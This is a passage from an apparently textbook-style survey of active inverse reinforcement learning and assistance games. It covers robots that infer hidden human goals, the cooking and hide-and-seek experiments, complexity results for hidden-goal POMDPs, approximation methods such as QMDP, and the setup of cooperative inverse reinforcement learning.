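Suppose that the person always replies optimally and that the learner sees the whole of $\pi_2$ after each episode. A reward $r$ is still possible only if it makes $\pi_2$ optimal, which means that for every action $a_H$

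$$\big(T_{\pi_1,\pi_2} - T_{\pi_1,a_H}\big)\,V_r \ge 0, \qquad V_r = (I - \gamma\, T_{\pi_1,\pi_2})^{-1} r$$

Here $V_r$ lists the value of each state under the two policies if $r$ is the true reward. The inequality means that in every state, the person's chosen action leads on average to states at least as valuable as those that $a_H$ would lead to. Since $V_r$ is linear in $r$, each episode adds a set of linear constraints, and a linear program can find a reward that satisfies them all. The learner picks one such reward by maximising a random linear function over the rewards that remain. It then works out the best joint policy for that reward and commits to its own part of that policy in the next episode.

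The learner thus acts as if its latest guess were correct, and learns from the person's response when that guess is wrong. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that the learner's average regret converges to zero with probability 1 under two assumptions. First, the person must respond optimally and break ties at random. Second, whenever the best joint policy for a guessed reward is suboptimal under the true reward, the person must have some optimal response that would be suboptimal if the guess were correct, so that the mistake can be detected. Each such mistake then has a chance of ruling out the guess, together with every other reward that predicts the same responses. There are only finitely many such groups of rewards, so the mistakes eventually stop.

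A simple example violates the second assumption. Suppose the learner can unlock one of two doors at a time, and the person likes both rooms but prefers the one on the right. The person goes through whichever door the learner unlocks, so the learner finds out that both rooms are better than the hallway but never which is better. It therefore goes on unlocking the left door about half the time. It could find out which room the person prefers by committing to unlock a door at random at each step and seeing which one the person tries. It never does this, because that policy is not optimal under either of its guesses about the person's preference. A learner with an information bonus might use that policy.

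Kleine Büning and colleagues also consider a learner with complete control over the person's transitions. They show that for any reward that depends only on the state, there is an environment in which the person's optimal policy identifies that reward, up to its scale and an added constant. Building this environment requires knowing the reward, so the learner can't use the result to find it. But the learner can build the environment for a guessed reward and check in a single episode whether the guess is right.

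In the experiments, the grid had 49 cells and three prizes, worth 1, 2 and 3. The learner could unlock two of the four doors around the cart at each step. After a few episodes, its regret was well below that of a learner that had seen only the person's response to the initial policy. Kleine Büning and colleagues then tried a Boltzmann-rational partner whose $\beta$ the learner did not know, and showed the learner single trajectories instead of whole policies. More trajectories under the same policy improved its estimate of the reward, but trajectories under new policies improved it much more.

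A noisy partner also makes it harder to decide how to help, even when the learner knows the reward. Suppose the partner, with $\beta = 1$, can go to a room worth 5 or into a corridor, where the learner can open a door to a prize worth 3. If the learner commits to opening the door, the partner chooses the corridor 12 percent of the time, and the expected reward is 4.76. Committing to keep the door shut makes the corridor worth nothing, so the partner almost never chooses it and the expected reward rises to 4.97. But if an episode starts in the corridor, opening the door is better. The best policy can therefore depend on where the episode starts, which rules out the usual dynamic programming, so the algorithm for noisy partners is only approximate.

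### Finding the moments that reveal a goal

Someone who fetches tomatoes may be making pasta sauce, salad or stew. If they then put kale into a bowl instead of a pan, stew becomes unlikely. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) calls a state a critical decision point if people with different goals would act differently there. The robot in the paper tries to bring about such states early.

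The robot has a finite list of goals, which take the place of θ. It does not need a reward function for each goal, because the designer supplies a bank of policies instead, each a plausible way of pursuing the goal. With $n_g$ policies in the bank for goal $g$, the robot's prediction for that goal is their average:

$$\bar\pi_g(a_H \mid s, H) = \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i=1}^{n_g} \pi_g^i(a_H \mid s, H)$$

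where $H$ is the history of the person's actions. The robot uses this average in the usual belief update. For example, suppose that three of the four policies for salad fetch lettuce next, but only one of the four for stew does. If the person fetches lettuce, the odds on salad over stew triple.

The score for a state adds up the disagreement between every pair of goals:

$$M(s,H) = \sum_{i<j} D\big(\bar\pi_{g_i}(\cdot \mid s,H),\; \bar\pi_{g_j}(\cdot \mid s,H)\big)$$

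$D$ can be any symmetric measure of the difference between two distributions. One choice is total variation distance, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. A state is a critical decision point if its score is above a chosen threshold. Averaging within each bank matters because two ways of making the same salad may begin differently, and that difference doesn't help distinguish salad from stew.

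Suppose four goals each have one predictable next action. If the actions are up, right, left and down, they differ for all six pairs of goals, so $M = 6$. (Ghose and colleagues score a similar state as 4 because they count diverging policies instead of pairs.) If every goal leads to a step right, all six distances are zero and $M = 0$. The table adds two states between these extremes and compares the score with information gain.

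| Next action for goals A, B, C and D | $M$ | Information gain if all four are equally likely (bits) | Information gain if only A and B remain, equally likely (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, right, left, down | 6 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Up, up, left, right | 5 | 1.50 | 0.00 |
| Up, right, up, up | 3 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Right, right, right, right | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When all four goals are equally likely, the two measures rank the states in the same order. But $M$ does not depend on the robot's belief, so it still counts disagreements with goals that the robot has ruled out. Once only A and B remain, the state that scores 3 reveals which one is the person's goal, while the state that scores 5 reveals nothing. However, the robot can compute $M$ for every state in advance if the history does not matter.

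To choose a move, the robot builds a tree of possible futures in which it and the person take turns. It considers its own feasible actions and draws the person's replies from the policies for the goal it thinks most likely. It gives each endpoint $\ell$ a cost

$$J(\ell) = \lambda_1 C_{\text{task}}(\ell) + \lambda_2 C_{\text{info}}(\ell)$$

where $C_{\text{info}}$ is low for revealing endpoints. The robot takes the first step towards the endpoint with the lowest cost, watches what the person does, updates its belief and builds a new tree. This is called receding-horizon planning.

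### Cooking together

Ghose and colleagues tested the method in a simulated kitchen with 30 recipes for oatmeal, parfait, pasta, salad, smoothies and stew. The person and the robot take turns, one action each, and only the person knows the recipe. Recipes take 18.7 steps on average if neither makes a wrong move.

The task cost favours general actions, which fit many recipes. If the robot is unsure between oatmeal and parfait, it fetches a spoon. That uses up a step the two recipes share, so the person soon has to fetch either salt, for oatmeal, or sugar, for parfait. The probing move wastes no effort if both recipes need the spoon, like the crust in Shah's pie example. But this approach relies on the simulation's rule that neither side can wait or repeat an action, whereas a real cook could stand back and let the robot fetch things.

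The recipes allow too many orders of steps for the robot to compare them all, so it estimates its beliefs with a neural network trained on 300,000 action sequences. The network identified the correct recipe for 84 percent of the sequences in a validation set. To calculate $C_{\text{info}}$, the robot compares the network's prediction from past actions with its prediction from possible future ones. The planner searches four moves ahead and considers the five most likely actions at each move. Ghose and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ to 1 and $\lambda_2$ to 10 by trial and error.

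They compared the robot with three others. One used Bayesian Delegation, an earlier method that infers the recipe from the person's actions and helps with the most likely one, without steering the person. Another looked for critical decision points but ignored the history. The third maximised information gain, following Sadigh and colleagues, with a second term that rewarded actions suited to the most likely recipe. The table gives the average number of steps beyond the minimum over three trials of each of the 30 recipes.

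| Method | Extra steps |
|---|---|
| Critical decision points, with history | 0.70 |
| Information gain | 7.02 |
| Critical decision points, without history | 9.46 |
| Bayesian Delegation | 11.0 |

The robot that used the history usually made its first correct guess in the first third of the recipe and its last wrong guess around the middle, both earlier than the other robots did.

The information-gain robot lost time by making specific moves too soon. In a trial on a physical robot arm, the person was making a kale and tomato smoothie, and the robot fetched an onion, which belongs in salads, stews and some of the pasta dishes. Ghose and colleagues explain that the robot tries to narrow its belief quickly, even towards the wrong recipe. A network that predicts recipes from sequences of actions may treat the onion as evidence no matter who fetched it, whereas a robot with an exact belief could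 not learn what the person wants from its own decision to fetch one. The second term made things worse, because it rewarded help with a single recipe when the most likely recipe was often wrong.

The comparison therefore does not show that information gain is a bad measure of what a move reveals, because the robots also differed in their task terms. A robot that combined information gain with general actions might have done much better. When Ghose and colleagues removed each term from their own method in turn, the effects were almost the reverse of what the names suggest. With only the task cost, the robot predicted the recipe well but took many unnecessary steps, while with only the information cost it took fewer but predicted poorly. In this kitchen, much of the steering evidently came from the preference for general actions.

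The robot arm took one extra step in the smoothie trial, compared with seven to ten for the other methods. In the parfait trial, it took three, compared with eight to ten. One of the researchers played the cook in both, so these trials show that the system runs on real hardware but provide little evidence of how other people would respond to it.

### Hide-and-seek

In the second study, the observed agent had a reason to keep its goal secret. A robot, the seeker, had to catch another robot, the hider, which followed one of several routes to a hiding place. The seeker knew the possible routes but not which one the hider had chosen, and it could see only what was in front of it. If the hider saw the seeker, it made a fixed evasive manoeuvre and then returned to its route.

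The seeker computed the critical decision points in advance for every cell of the map, using a threshold of 4. Its planner looked five steps ahead, and the cost of each future was

$$J = \frac{\lambda_1 C_{\text{task}} + \lambda_2 C_{\text{info}}}{b(g)}$$

Here $C_{\text{task}}$ is the distance between the two robots, $C_{\text{info}}$ is the distance from the hider to the nearest critical decision point, and $b(g)$ is the seeker's belief that the hider is following route $g$. Dividing by the belief increases the penalty on futures based on unlikely routes. In the resulting strategy, the seeker let itself be seen so that the hider would flee towards a critical decision point, and then moved out of the hider's view. The hider revealed its route by returning to it, and the seeker went to intercept the hider.

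Ghose and colleagues ran 20 episodes with a simulated hider in each of four environments. In all four, the steering seeker caught the hider faster than seekers that explored at random or chased the hider. The chasing seeker kept triggering evasive manoeuvres, which were the same for every route and so revealed nothing. In a real room, with a researcher controlling the hider, the steering seeker needed 27 steps on average, compared with about 51 for chasing and about 66 for random exploration.

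Both studies assume that the person's goal is on the list and never changes, and that the person makes no mistakes. The bank of policies must also include the way the person actually behaves. A hider who realised what the seeker was doing could stay on the run a little longer instead of returning to the route, but the seeker's model does not allow for this.

### What a fixed weight leaves out

Sadigh and colleagues' car and Ghose and colleagues' robot both use weights that a designer chose by hand. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, puts $\lambda$ on the information term of the car's objective instead of the task term, which is equivalent to replacing $\lambda$ with its reciprocal. She notes that an optimal POMDP policy would balance learning and driving without a weight, and that the researchers used one because the POMDP was intractable.

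Suppose two cars can each make the nudge that gains 0.5 bits and loses 2 units of task reward. One car has to change lanes before the next exit, and the other will stay in its lane for an hour. Finding out whether the driver will yield saves the first car 6 units on average, by preventing failed merges, and saves the second car nothing. Only the first car should nudge, for a net gain of 4. But the two nudges score the same within the planner's short horizon, so both cars nudge with $\lambda = 0.2$ and neither does with $\lambda = 0.3$. An optimal POMDP policy makes the right choice for both cars because it values information only by the later reward it makes possible, as it did in the parcel problem.

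The effect of a fixed weight $\lambda$ also depends on the units of reward. If a designer doubles every task reward, the optimal POMDP policy stays the same, but the car nudges only if $\lambda$ is below 0.125.

Even so, a car that plans only a few moments ahead may need the bonus. Most of the benefit of knowing what a driver is like comes after the car's planning horizon, so without a bonus the car would have little reason to probe. The bonus's weight stands in for that missing benefit. Ideally, the weight would vary with the belief, the traffic and the distance to the exit, but finding the right value for each situation would mean solving the POMDP.

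Another option is to solve the POMDP approximately. Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer (2017), in *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants*, did this for freeway lane changes, using a tree search that samples possible futures. They also compared a planner that knew every driver's hidden traits with one that assumed all drivers were alike. The first did significantly better, and the difference is roughly the most a car could gain by inferring the traits.

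## Assisting a user with a hidden goal, and why exact planning is hard

The designers of the probing car and the kitchen robot chose weights by hand because they could not solve the POMDP exactly. Computer scientists have proved a good deal about how hard exact solutions are, even for an assistant that is unsure only about what its user wants. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, call this problem a hidden-goal MDP. It consists of:

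- a set of world states $S$ and a finite set of goals $G$, with a probability distribution over each for the start of an episode
- the user's actions $A$ and the assistant's actions $A'$, which usually include doing nothing
- transition probabilities $T(s,g,a,s')$ and rewards $R(s,g,a)$, both of which may depend on the goal $g$
- the user's policy $\pi(a \mid s,g)$, which need not be a good one.

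The user and the assistant take turns. The assistant sees the world state and the user's actions but not $g$, and it tries to maximise the expected total reward of the episode. In active IRL terms, the user is the demonstrator, the assistant is the learner, and $g$ is the reward parameter θ. Once $g$ is fixed, the user's reactions become part of the transition probabilities, as in Shah's formulation, so the problem is an ordinary MDP. A hidden-goal MDP is therefore a collection of MDPs over the same states, one for each goal, and the assistant does not know which one it is in.

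Fern and colleagues tested such assistants on 12 computer science students. In one game, the player crossed a seven-by-seven grid to fetch something and had to open a door at every step, unless the assistant had already opened the right one. Two versions of the assistant saved 51 and 55 percent of the player's actions. Opening doors at random would have saved 25 percent, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78 percent. In a cooking game with eight recipes, they saved 54 and 64 percent. A third test used a log of 810 requests to open or save files in a hierarchy of 226 folders. With a simulated user, the assistant reduced average clicks to 1.23, from 1.37 with an existing folder predictor. None of these assistants solved its hidden-goal MDP exactly.

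### How quickly plans multiply

An assistant that learns as it goes needs a contingent plan, which specifies a first action and then another action for every possible sequence of observations. If the assistant has three actions and the user can respond to each in two ways, a four-turn plan has to cover 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 situations, with three choices in each, so there are $3^{15}$ plans, or about 14 million. A five-turn plan has to cover 31 situations, so there are $3^{31}$ plans, or about 618 trillion. A computer that checked a million plans per second would need about 14 seconds for the four-turn plans and 20 years for the five-turn plans.

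Dynamic programming avoids checking every plan by treating two histories as one if they lead to the same state and the same belief. In the parcel problem this saves nearly all the work. Twenty fork demonstrations can produce about a million different sequences, but the belief depends only on how many times each branch came up, so there are only 21 possible beliefs.

The same merging works whenever θ never changes and the user follows a fixed policy, since the belief then depends only on how often the user took each action in each state. But with $K$ combinations of state and action, there are $\binom{T+K-1}{K-1}$ possible tallies after $T$ observations. For 20 observations, that is 21 when $K = 2$ but about 69 billion when $K = 20$. A household robot sees its user in so many different states that few observations repeat.

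### What PSPACE-complete means

Complexity theorists classify problems by how the effort of solving them grows with the length of their description. A problem is in P if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of that length. A problem is in NP if an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, although finding one may take far longer. A problem is in PSPACE if an algorithm can solve it with an amount of memory that grows polynomially, although the time may grow exponentially. P lies within NP, and NP within PSPACE. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it belongs to PSPACE and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every other problem in PSPACE. Nobody has proved that the three classes differ, but a polynomial-time algorithm for a PSPACE-complete problem would be a great surprise.

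*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proved that, for a POMDP with a fixed number of steps, it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether any policy has an expected reward of at least a given amount. Polynomial-time algorithms for ordinary MDPs were already known.

An algorithm needs only modest memory because it never has to store a whole contingent plan. It can fill in one branch, compute its value, and erase it before starting the next. Brice, Cano and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, use this method even for a version in which an adversary chooses the initial state. They write the horizon with one symbol per step, so a thousand-step problem has a description at least a thousand symbols long.

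Observations raise the complexity of planning from NP to PSPACE. If a planner never observes anything, its plan is just a list of actions, which is short enough to write down and check. Planning is then NP-complete, as Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*. With observations, the plan becomes a tree that can take exponentially long just to write down. Restricting the planner to policies with short descriptions only partly helps. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, calculating the expected reward of even one such policy is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

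### A logical formula disguised as a user

A hidden goal looks like a much milder form of uncertainty than a general POMDP allows, because the assistant can see the entire world state and the one thing it can't see never changes. Fern and colleagues nevertheless proved that hidden-goal MDPs are PSPACE-complete, even when every action has a certain outcome. Their proof starts from a logic problem already known to be PSPACE-complete, which is to decide whether a formula like this one is true:

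$$\forall x_1\, \exists x_2\, \forall x_3 \cdots \exists x_n \;\big(C_1 \wedge C_2 \wedge \dots \wedge C_m\big)$$

Each variable is true or false, and each clause $C_i$ is a list of conditions on the variables that holds if at least one condition is met. The formula is true if, for every value of $x_1$, there is a value of $x_2$ such that, for every value of $x_3$, and so on through the last variable, all the clauses hold.

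The user and the assistant set the formula's variables in turn. The user's hidden goal is one of the clauses, chosen at random, and the user tosses a coin to set each of their own variables. The assistant earns a reward of 1 if the hidden clause is true at the end and 0 otherwise. Since any clause could be the goal, the assistant can be certain of the reward only if it has a strategy for responding to the user that makes every clause true, however the coins land. Such a strategy exists exactly when the formula is true. An algorithm that could quickly tell whether the assistant's best expected reward is 1 could therefore decide just as quickly whether any such formula is true.

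With two switches and the goals "at least one is on" and "at least one is off", the assistant always succeeds if it moves second, because it can set its switch opposite to the user's. If it had to move first, its expected reward would be 0.75. In a long row of switches, the assistant must also consider how each setting limits what it can do later.

In this construction, the assistant can see whether the hidden clause already holds, but this doesn't help it. If the clause holds, the remaining switches don't matter. If not, the goal could be any clause that doesn't yet hold, so the assistant still has to satisfy all of them. The user's coin tosses are essential to the proof, because planning in a POMDP with deterministic transitions and observations is only NP-complete. A hidden-goal MDP with deterministic transitions can still include an unpredictable user.

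Fern and colleagues call the problems in their proof "quite pathological", because the user's actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until it is too late to use the information. Real users tend to reveal their goals earlier, as when someone who wants coffee walks towards the coffee machine.

### Choosing questions is hard too

Exact planning remains hard even when observations are informative, as Chadès, Carwardine and colleagues (2012) prove in *MOMDPs*. They study hidden-model MDPs, which come from conservation biology. A manager can see how an animal population is doing but does not know which of several models correctly predicts its response to conservation measures. Like a hidden goal, the correct model belongs to a finite list and never changes.

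Chadès and colleagues show that hidden-model MDPs are PSPACE-complete by starting from a problem called state disambiguation. In this problem, a planner may ask at most $N$ questions to find out which of several possible values of θ is the true one, and it earns $u(\theta)$ if it identifies θ with certainty. Each possible answer to a question is compatible with some values of θ but not others. If several answers are compatible with the true θ, one of them comes up at random. Deciding whether any questioning strategy can reach a given expected payoff is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. Chadès and colleagues turn this into a hidden-model MDP by making each question an action, each answer a visible state and each θ a possible model.

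This proof is closer to active IRL than the one about switches is, because the planner only asks questions and then announces its conclusion. The answers are informative, and the hard part is choosing the questions. How useful a question is depends on which questions can follow it, as with the hallway and the 16 cupboards in the section on starting states.

### Plans without a last step

So far the number of steps has been fixed. When the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can solve POMDPs in general. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, proved that it is undecidable whether a POMDP has a policy whose chance of success exceeds a given threshold. The same is true for total reward, with or without discounting.

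With discounting, this matters little in practice, because distant rewards hardly count. If the discount factor is 0.9 and no reward is larger than 1, everything after the first 66 steps adds less than 0.01 to the total. A planner can ignore those later steps and solve a fixed-horizon problem. Without discounting, there is no such cut-off, and even approximating the best chance of success is undecidable.

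The proof by Madani and colleagues relies on a hidden state that keeps changing while the planner acts. A reward parameter that never changes is easier to handle. Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, study a planner that sees the state of the world and faces one of finitely many environments, drawn from a known prior. Hidden-goal and hidden-model MDPs have this same structure. For objectives such as eventually reaching a given state, they give an algorithm that approximates the best chance of success to any precision. The algorithm needs at most exponential memory, and only polynomial memory if the transition probabilities are fractions with small denominators.

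The algorithm works because a planner cannot stay uncertain forever about something that affects what it sees. An action is distinguishing if two of the remaining environments give different probabilities for its outcome. Each distinguishing action tends to lower the probability of a wrong environment relative to the true one. A single surprising outcome can make the planner less certain, but on average its uncertainty never grows. After enough distinguishing actions, at least one environment very likely has a probability close to zero. The algorithm then drops that environment, which changes the value by at most the environment's remaining probability, and repeats the process with the others. Once only one environment is left, the problem is an ordinary MDP. If the planner stops taking distinguishing actions before then, the remaining environments behave identically under the actions it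 takes, so it no longer matters which is the true one.

Bordais and Raskin prove that, even with only two environments, no algorithm can approximate the best chance of success in polynomial time unless P equals NP, when the required precision is part of the input.

*The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) uses two card games to show how a planner can learn which environment it is in. In the first game, one card is missing from a deck of 52. The player may look at the top card and reshuffle as often as they like before naming the missing card. A player who waits until the other 51 cards have turned up can answer with certainty. In the second game, the deck has one duplicate card instead. No number of draws can rule out a card completely, but a player who draws for long enough can make the chance of a mistake as small as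 they like.

A single action by a demonstrator who never errs can rule out a reward for good, whereas an action by a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator can only make a reward more or less likely. Chatterjee and colleagues show that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether a planner can get arbitrarily close to certain success in every environment. The problem can be solved in polynomial time when the number of environments is fixed. For general POMDPs, the corresponding question is undecidable.

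### An MDP for every candidate reward

These results all assume that the planner is given the user's policy, which the learner in IRL usually has to compute. A robot's designer can measure how often an unreliable sensor is wrong by testing it, but the Boltzmann formula uses $Q^*_\theta$, so the learner has to solve an MDP for each candidate reward before it can interpret a single action.

Fern and colleagues solve two MDPs for each goal. The first leaves out the assistant and predicts how the user would act alone. The second includes the assistant's actions and gives the best way to help if that is the goal. After each episode, the assistant updates its model of the user to match what the user did. This captures personal habits, such as always taking the same route whichever doors the assistant opens. But it changes the second MDP for every goal, so the assistant must solve them all again.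 In the cooking game this took too long, so the assistant kept its initial model of the user throughout.

Solving an MDP takes polynomial time, so solving one for each of eight recipes is easy. But the number of candidates can grow very quickly when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Ten features with five possible values for each weight give $5^{10}$ candidates, or almost ten million MDPs to solve. Sampling a few hundred rewards from the belief reduces the number, but the learner then has to draw new samples as the belief changes. If the user teaches on purpose, the planner must also choose an action for the user under every possible goal, which adds more work.

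### When the user can ignore bad help

The assistant's task is easier in what Fern and colleagues call a helper-action MDP, where each of the user's actions has a matching helper action, such as opening the door that the user is about to walk through. The assistant receives a reward of 1 each time the user takes the action that matches its help. Users always accept help that suits their goal, and other help does them no harm. An assistant that knew the goal would never have its help rejected, so regret is the number of rejections.

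Finding the best policy is still PSPACE-complete in general, but a simple greedy rule does well. The assistant keeps a list of the goals that the user's actions have not ruled out. For each helper action, it adds up the prior probabilities of the listed goals that the action suits, and it picks the action with the largest total.

Every rejection at least halves the total prior probability of the goals on the list. If the helper action suited goals with at least half of that probability, the rejection rules all of them out. If it suited goals with less than half, the action the user took instead also suited goals with less than half, because otherwise the assistant would have picked the helper action matching it. Only goals that suit the user's action stay on the list.

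If the user's goal has prior probability $b_0(g)$, there can therefore be at most $\log_2 (1/b_0(g))$ rejections, and the expected number of rejections is at most the entropy of the prior. With 226 equally likely goals, the assistant gets at most seven rejections in an episode, however long it lasts. In some problems, even the best assistant averages half as many rejections as this bound allows. An assistant that doesn't know how likely the goals are can treat them as equally likely, and will get at most $\log_2 |G|$ rejections.

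If the user has only one acceptable action in each state for each goal, the greedy rule is optimal, because the user does the same thing whatever the assistant tries and the assistant's choice therefore doesn't affect what it learns. Deterministic transitions also make it easy to find the policy with the fewest mistakes in the worst case. The number of mistakes depends on how the routes to the goals branch. If eight rooms lie at the ends of a corridor that keeps splitting in two, the assistant may be wrong three times. If they lie along one corridor, it can keep opening the door straight ahead and will be wrong at most once.

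But users often have several equally good actions, such as passing an obstacle on either side. The assistant's help can then influence which one they take, and so what the assistant learns. Even if the number of good actions in each state is limited, minimising the worst-case number of mistakes is NP-complete.

The door game is a helper-action MDP because opening the wrong door leaves the player no worse off. The cooking game is not, because a player can't ignore an ingredient the assistant fetched by mistake.

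### Acting as if the goal will soon be known

For hidden-goal MDPs in general, Fern and colleagues use a shortcut called QMDP. Let $Q_\theta(s,a)$ be the total reward the assistant could expect if it took action $a$ now and then acted optimally, knowing θ. QMDP averages these values over the belief:

$$Q_{\text{MDP}}(s,a,b) = \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, Q_\theta(s,a)$$

The assistant takes the action with the highest average. It accounts for its current uncertainty about which action is best, but assumes that this uncertainty will vanish right after it acts. It therefore gives an action no credit for the information it provides, since it expects to have that information anyway.

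In the parcel problem, a learner that knew θ would earn 10 from its delivery. QMDP therefore gives any request a value of −1 + 10 = 9, whatever it might reveal:

| Action | Value if A is right | Value if B is right | QMDP value at a belief of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver to A | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Deliver to B | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| Request a corridor demonstration | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Request a fork demonstration | 9 | 9 | 9 |

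The fork and the corridor get the same value at every belief, although a corridor demonstration can never teach the learner anything. If the learner always breaks the tie in favour of the fork, it asks until one branch leads by three, because delivering at a lead of two is worth 8.82, less than the 9 it assigns to asking again. Its total is then 4.85, compared with 5.88 for the optimal policy and 5.00 for greedy selection. If it breaks the tie by tossing a coin, half of its requests are for corridors and its average total is zero, the same as for delivering at random without asking. If the penalty for a fork demonstration is even slightly larger than for a corridor one, the learner requests corridor demonstrations forever.

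QMDP assumes that complete information is always one step away, so the learner keeps asking for too long and has no reason to prefer one question over another. Greedy selection makes the opposite mistake. It treats every answer as the last one the learner will get, so the learner stops asking too soon.

QMDP worked for Fern and colleagues because their users revealed their goals without being asked. Someone heading for the gold keeps walking towards it whether or not the assistant helps, so the assistant can wait for the goal to become clear and help where it can. In active IRL, the learner may find out nothing unless it makes the right request, and QMDP can't identify that request.

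Fern and colleagues suggest that an assistant able to ask questions could search a few steps ahead and use QMDP only to evaluate the situations at the end of the search. In the parcel problem, a two-step search still gives the fork and the corridor the same value, 7, but a three-step search gives the fork 6.56 and the corridor 6.00. In a shallower search, QMDP's estimate of the reward for asking again is higher than the value of any delivery the learner might make.

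### Planning for the beliefs that come up

Other approximations do account for the value of the information an action provides, and they reduce computation by planning for only some of the possible beliefs. As with the two deliveries in the parcel problem, the expected reward of any contingent plan is a straight line when plotted against the belief. An exact solver has to keep every line that is highest at some belief, and the number of these lines can grow very rapidly with the horizon. A point-based solver samples beliefs from simulated episodes and keeps only the best line at each one.

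In the parcel problem, a learner that starts with a belief of 0.5 and acts optimally reaches only five beliefs: 0.06, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.94. A point-based solver that plans for these five finds the optimal policy for this learner, even though its lines may underestimate the value of other beliefs.

Chadès and colleagues compared exact and point-based solvers on a plan to protect the Gouldian finch, a threatened Australian bird. The manager could control feral cats, improve fire and grazing management, put up nest boxes, or do nothing. Four experts predicted how each measure would affect the birds' prospects, and the hidden variable was which expert was right. The visible state was whether the population's chance of survival was high or low.

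Even for this small problem, an exact solver ran out of memory when planning more than five years ahead. A five-year plan already required it to keep 3,753 lines. Point-based solvers did much better. After half an hour, the best of them was changing its value estimates by at most 0.055 from one round to the next, where a good year was worth up to 20. A method that spread its beliefs over a regular grid was still changing its estimates by 1.28.

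Solvers can also save computation by keeping beliefs about only the hidden part of the state. In a larger version of the finch problem, with 81 visible states and two experts, a standard exact solver took 704 seconds to plan four years ahead. A solver that kept beliefs only about the experts took 0.59 seconds. The same saving is possible when the reward parameter is the only thing the learner cannot see.

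In one simulation, the expert who favoured nest boxes was right. The manager following the approximate strategy first tried fire and grazing management, as well as cat control, and for a time believed the expert who favoured controlling cats. The manager settled on nest boxes only after several years. In other simulations, the right expert was one of two who both recommended fire and grazing management. The manager could not tell which of the two was right, but found the right measure without needing to know.

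Tree search goes further and plans only for the current belief. The assistant samples a few possible goals and user responses for each of its own actions, repeats this for several steps, and averages the results. The number of samples needn't grow with the number of states, but the work still grows exponentially with the depth of the search. Fern and colleagues tested this on simulated players of the door game. Searching three steps ahead increased the savings from 54 to 62 percent, and the time per action from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. In the cooking game, searching made no significant difference. The simulated players followed exactly the policy the assistant expected, so searching might help less with real people. A later section covers an assistant that uses a neural network to guide its search through a far larger set of goals.

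### Hard in the worst case

A proof of PSPACE-completeness shows that some problems in a family are hard, but not how common the hard ones are. It also concerns exact answers. In the proof with the switches, it is hard to decide whether the assistant can expect a reward of exactly 1 or slightly less. If every clause depends on three different switches, an assistant that sets its own switches by tossing a coin gets an average reward of 0.875 without planning.

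Bovy and colleagues prove that solving a POMDP exactly can be PSPACE-hard even if the planner has a 50 percent chance of seeing the complete true state at every step. After 20 steps, the chance that the state has remained hidden the whole time is about one in a million. The proof depends on these rare episodes because they still contribute a tiny amount to the expected reward, and an exact solver has to get that amount right.

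Approximation can be hard too. Brice and colleagues prove that approximating the value of a POMDP is also PSPACE-complete when the required precision is part of the input. A designer can't count on any shortcut to work for every user and every task, and needs a reason to expect it to work for the one at hand. For the doors, the reason was that players revealed their goals with almost every step. An assistant whose users wait silently for it to ask the right question would need a different shortcut.

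## A demonstrator who teaches on purpose

People behave differently when they know someone is trying to learn from them. A person making coffee alone makes it the quickest way. With a robot watching, the same person might point out where the spare coffee is, or show what to do if the pot has been on the hot plate too long. The demonstrators in earlier sections never teach in this way. Most follow a fixed rule, such as the Boltzmann formula, and even the cart driver who responded to the learner's policy was only trying to collect prizes.

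Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the teaching as well as the learning. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), also called an assistance game, a person and a robot play a game that consists of:

- a set of world states $S$, which both players see
- actions $A^H$ for the person and $A^R$ for the robot, which both players also see
- transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a_H, a_R)$
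- a reward parameter θ from a set $\Theta$, which only the person knows
- a reward function $R(s, a_H, a_R; \theta)$, which gives both players the same reward
- a prior over the initial state and θ, which both players know, and a discount factor.

CIRL differs from a hidden-goal MDP mainly in treating the person's policy as part of the solution rather than as a fixed part of the problem. The reward function contains no bonus for teaching or learning. The person teaches when a better-informed robot will earn more reward for both of them, and the robot learns for the same reason.

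### One planner for two players

Finding the best pair of policies for a team is usually much harder than solving a POMDP, because each player may have seen things that the other has not. In CIRL, θ is the only thing that one player knows and the other doesn't, and it never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a POMDP with a single decision-maker, the coordinator.

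The coordinator sees the states and actions but not θ. At each step, it gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule $\delta$, which assigns an action to every possible θ. The person looks up the true θ in the rule and takes that action. The coordinator then rules out every θ for which the rule prescribed a different action:

$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\, \mathbb{1}[\delta(\theta) = a_H]$$

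The hidden state is still the pair $(s, \theta)$, so the POMDP has $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ states. There is always an optimal pair of policies in which the robot needs to remember only its belief about θ.

The coordinator chooses $\delta$, so it controls how informative the person's next action will be. The robot learns nothing from the action if the rule assigns the same one to every θ. It learns θ immediately if each θ has a different action, but some of those actions may earn little reward.

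### Paperclips and staples

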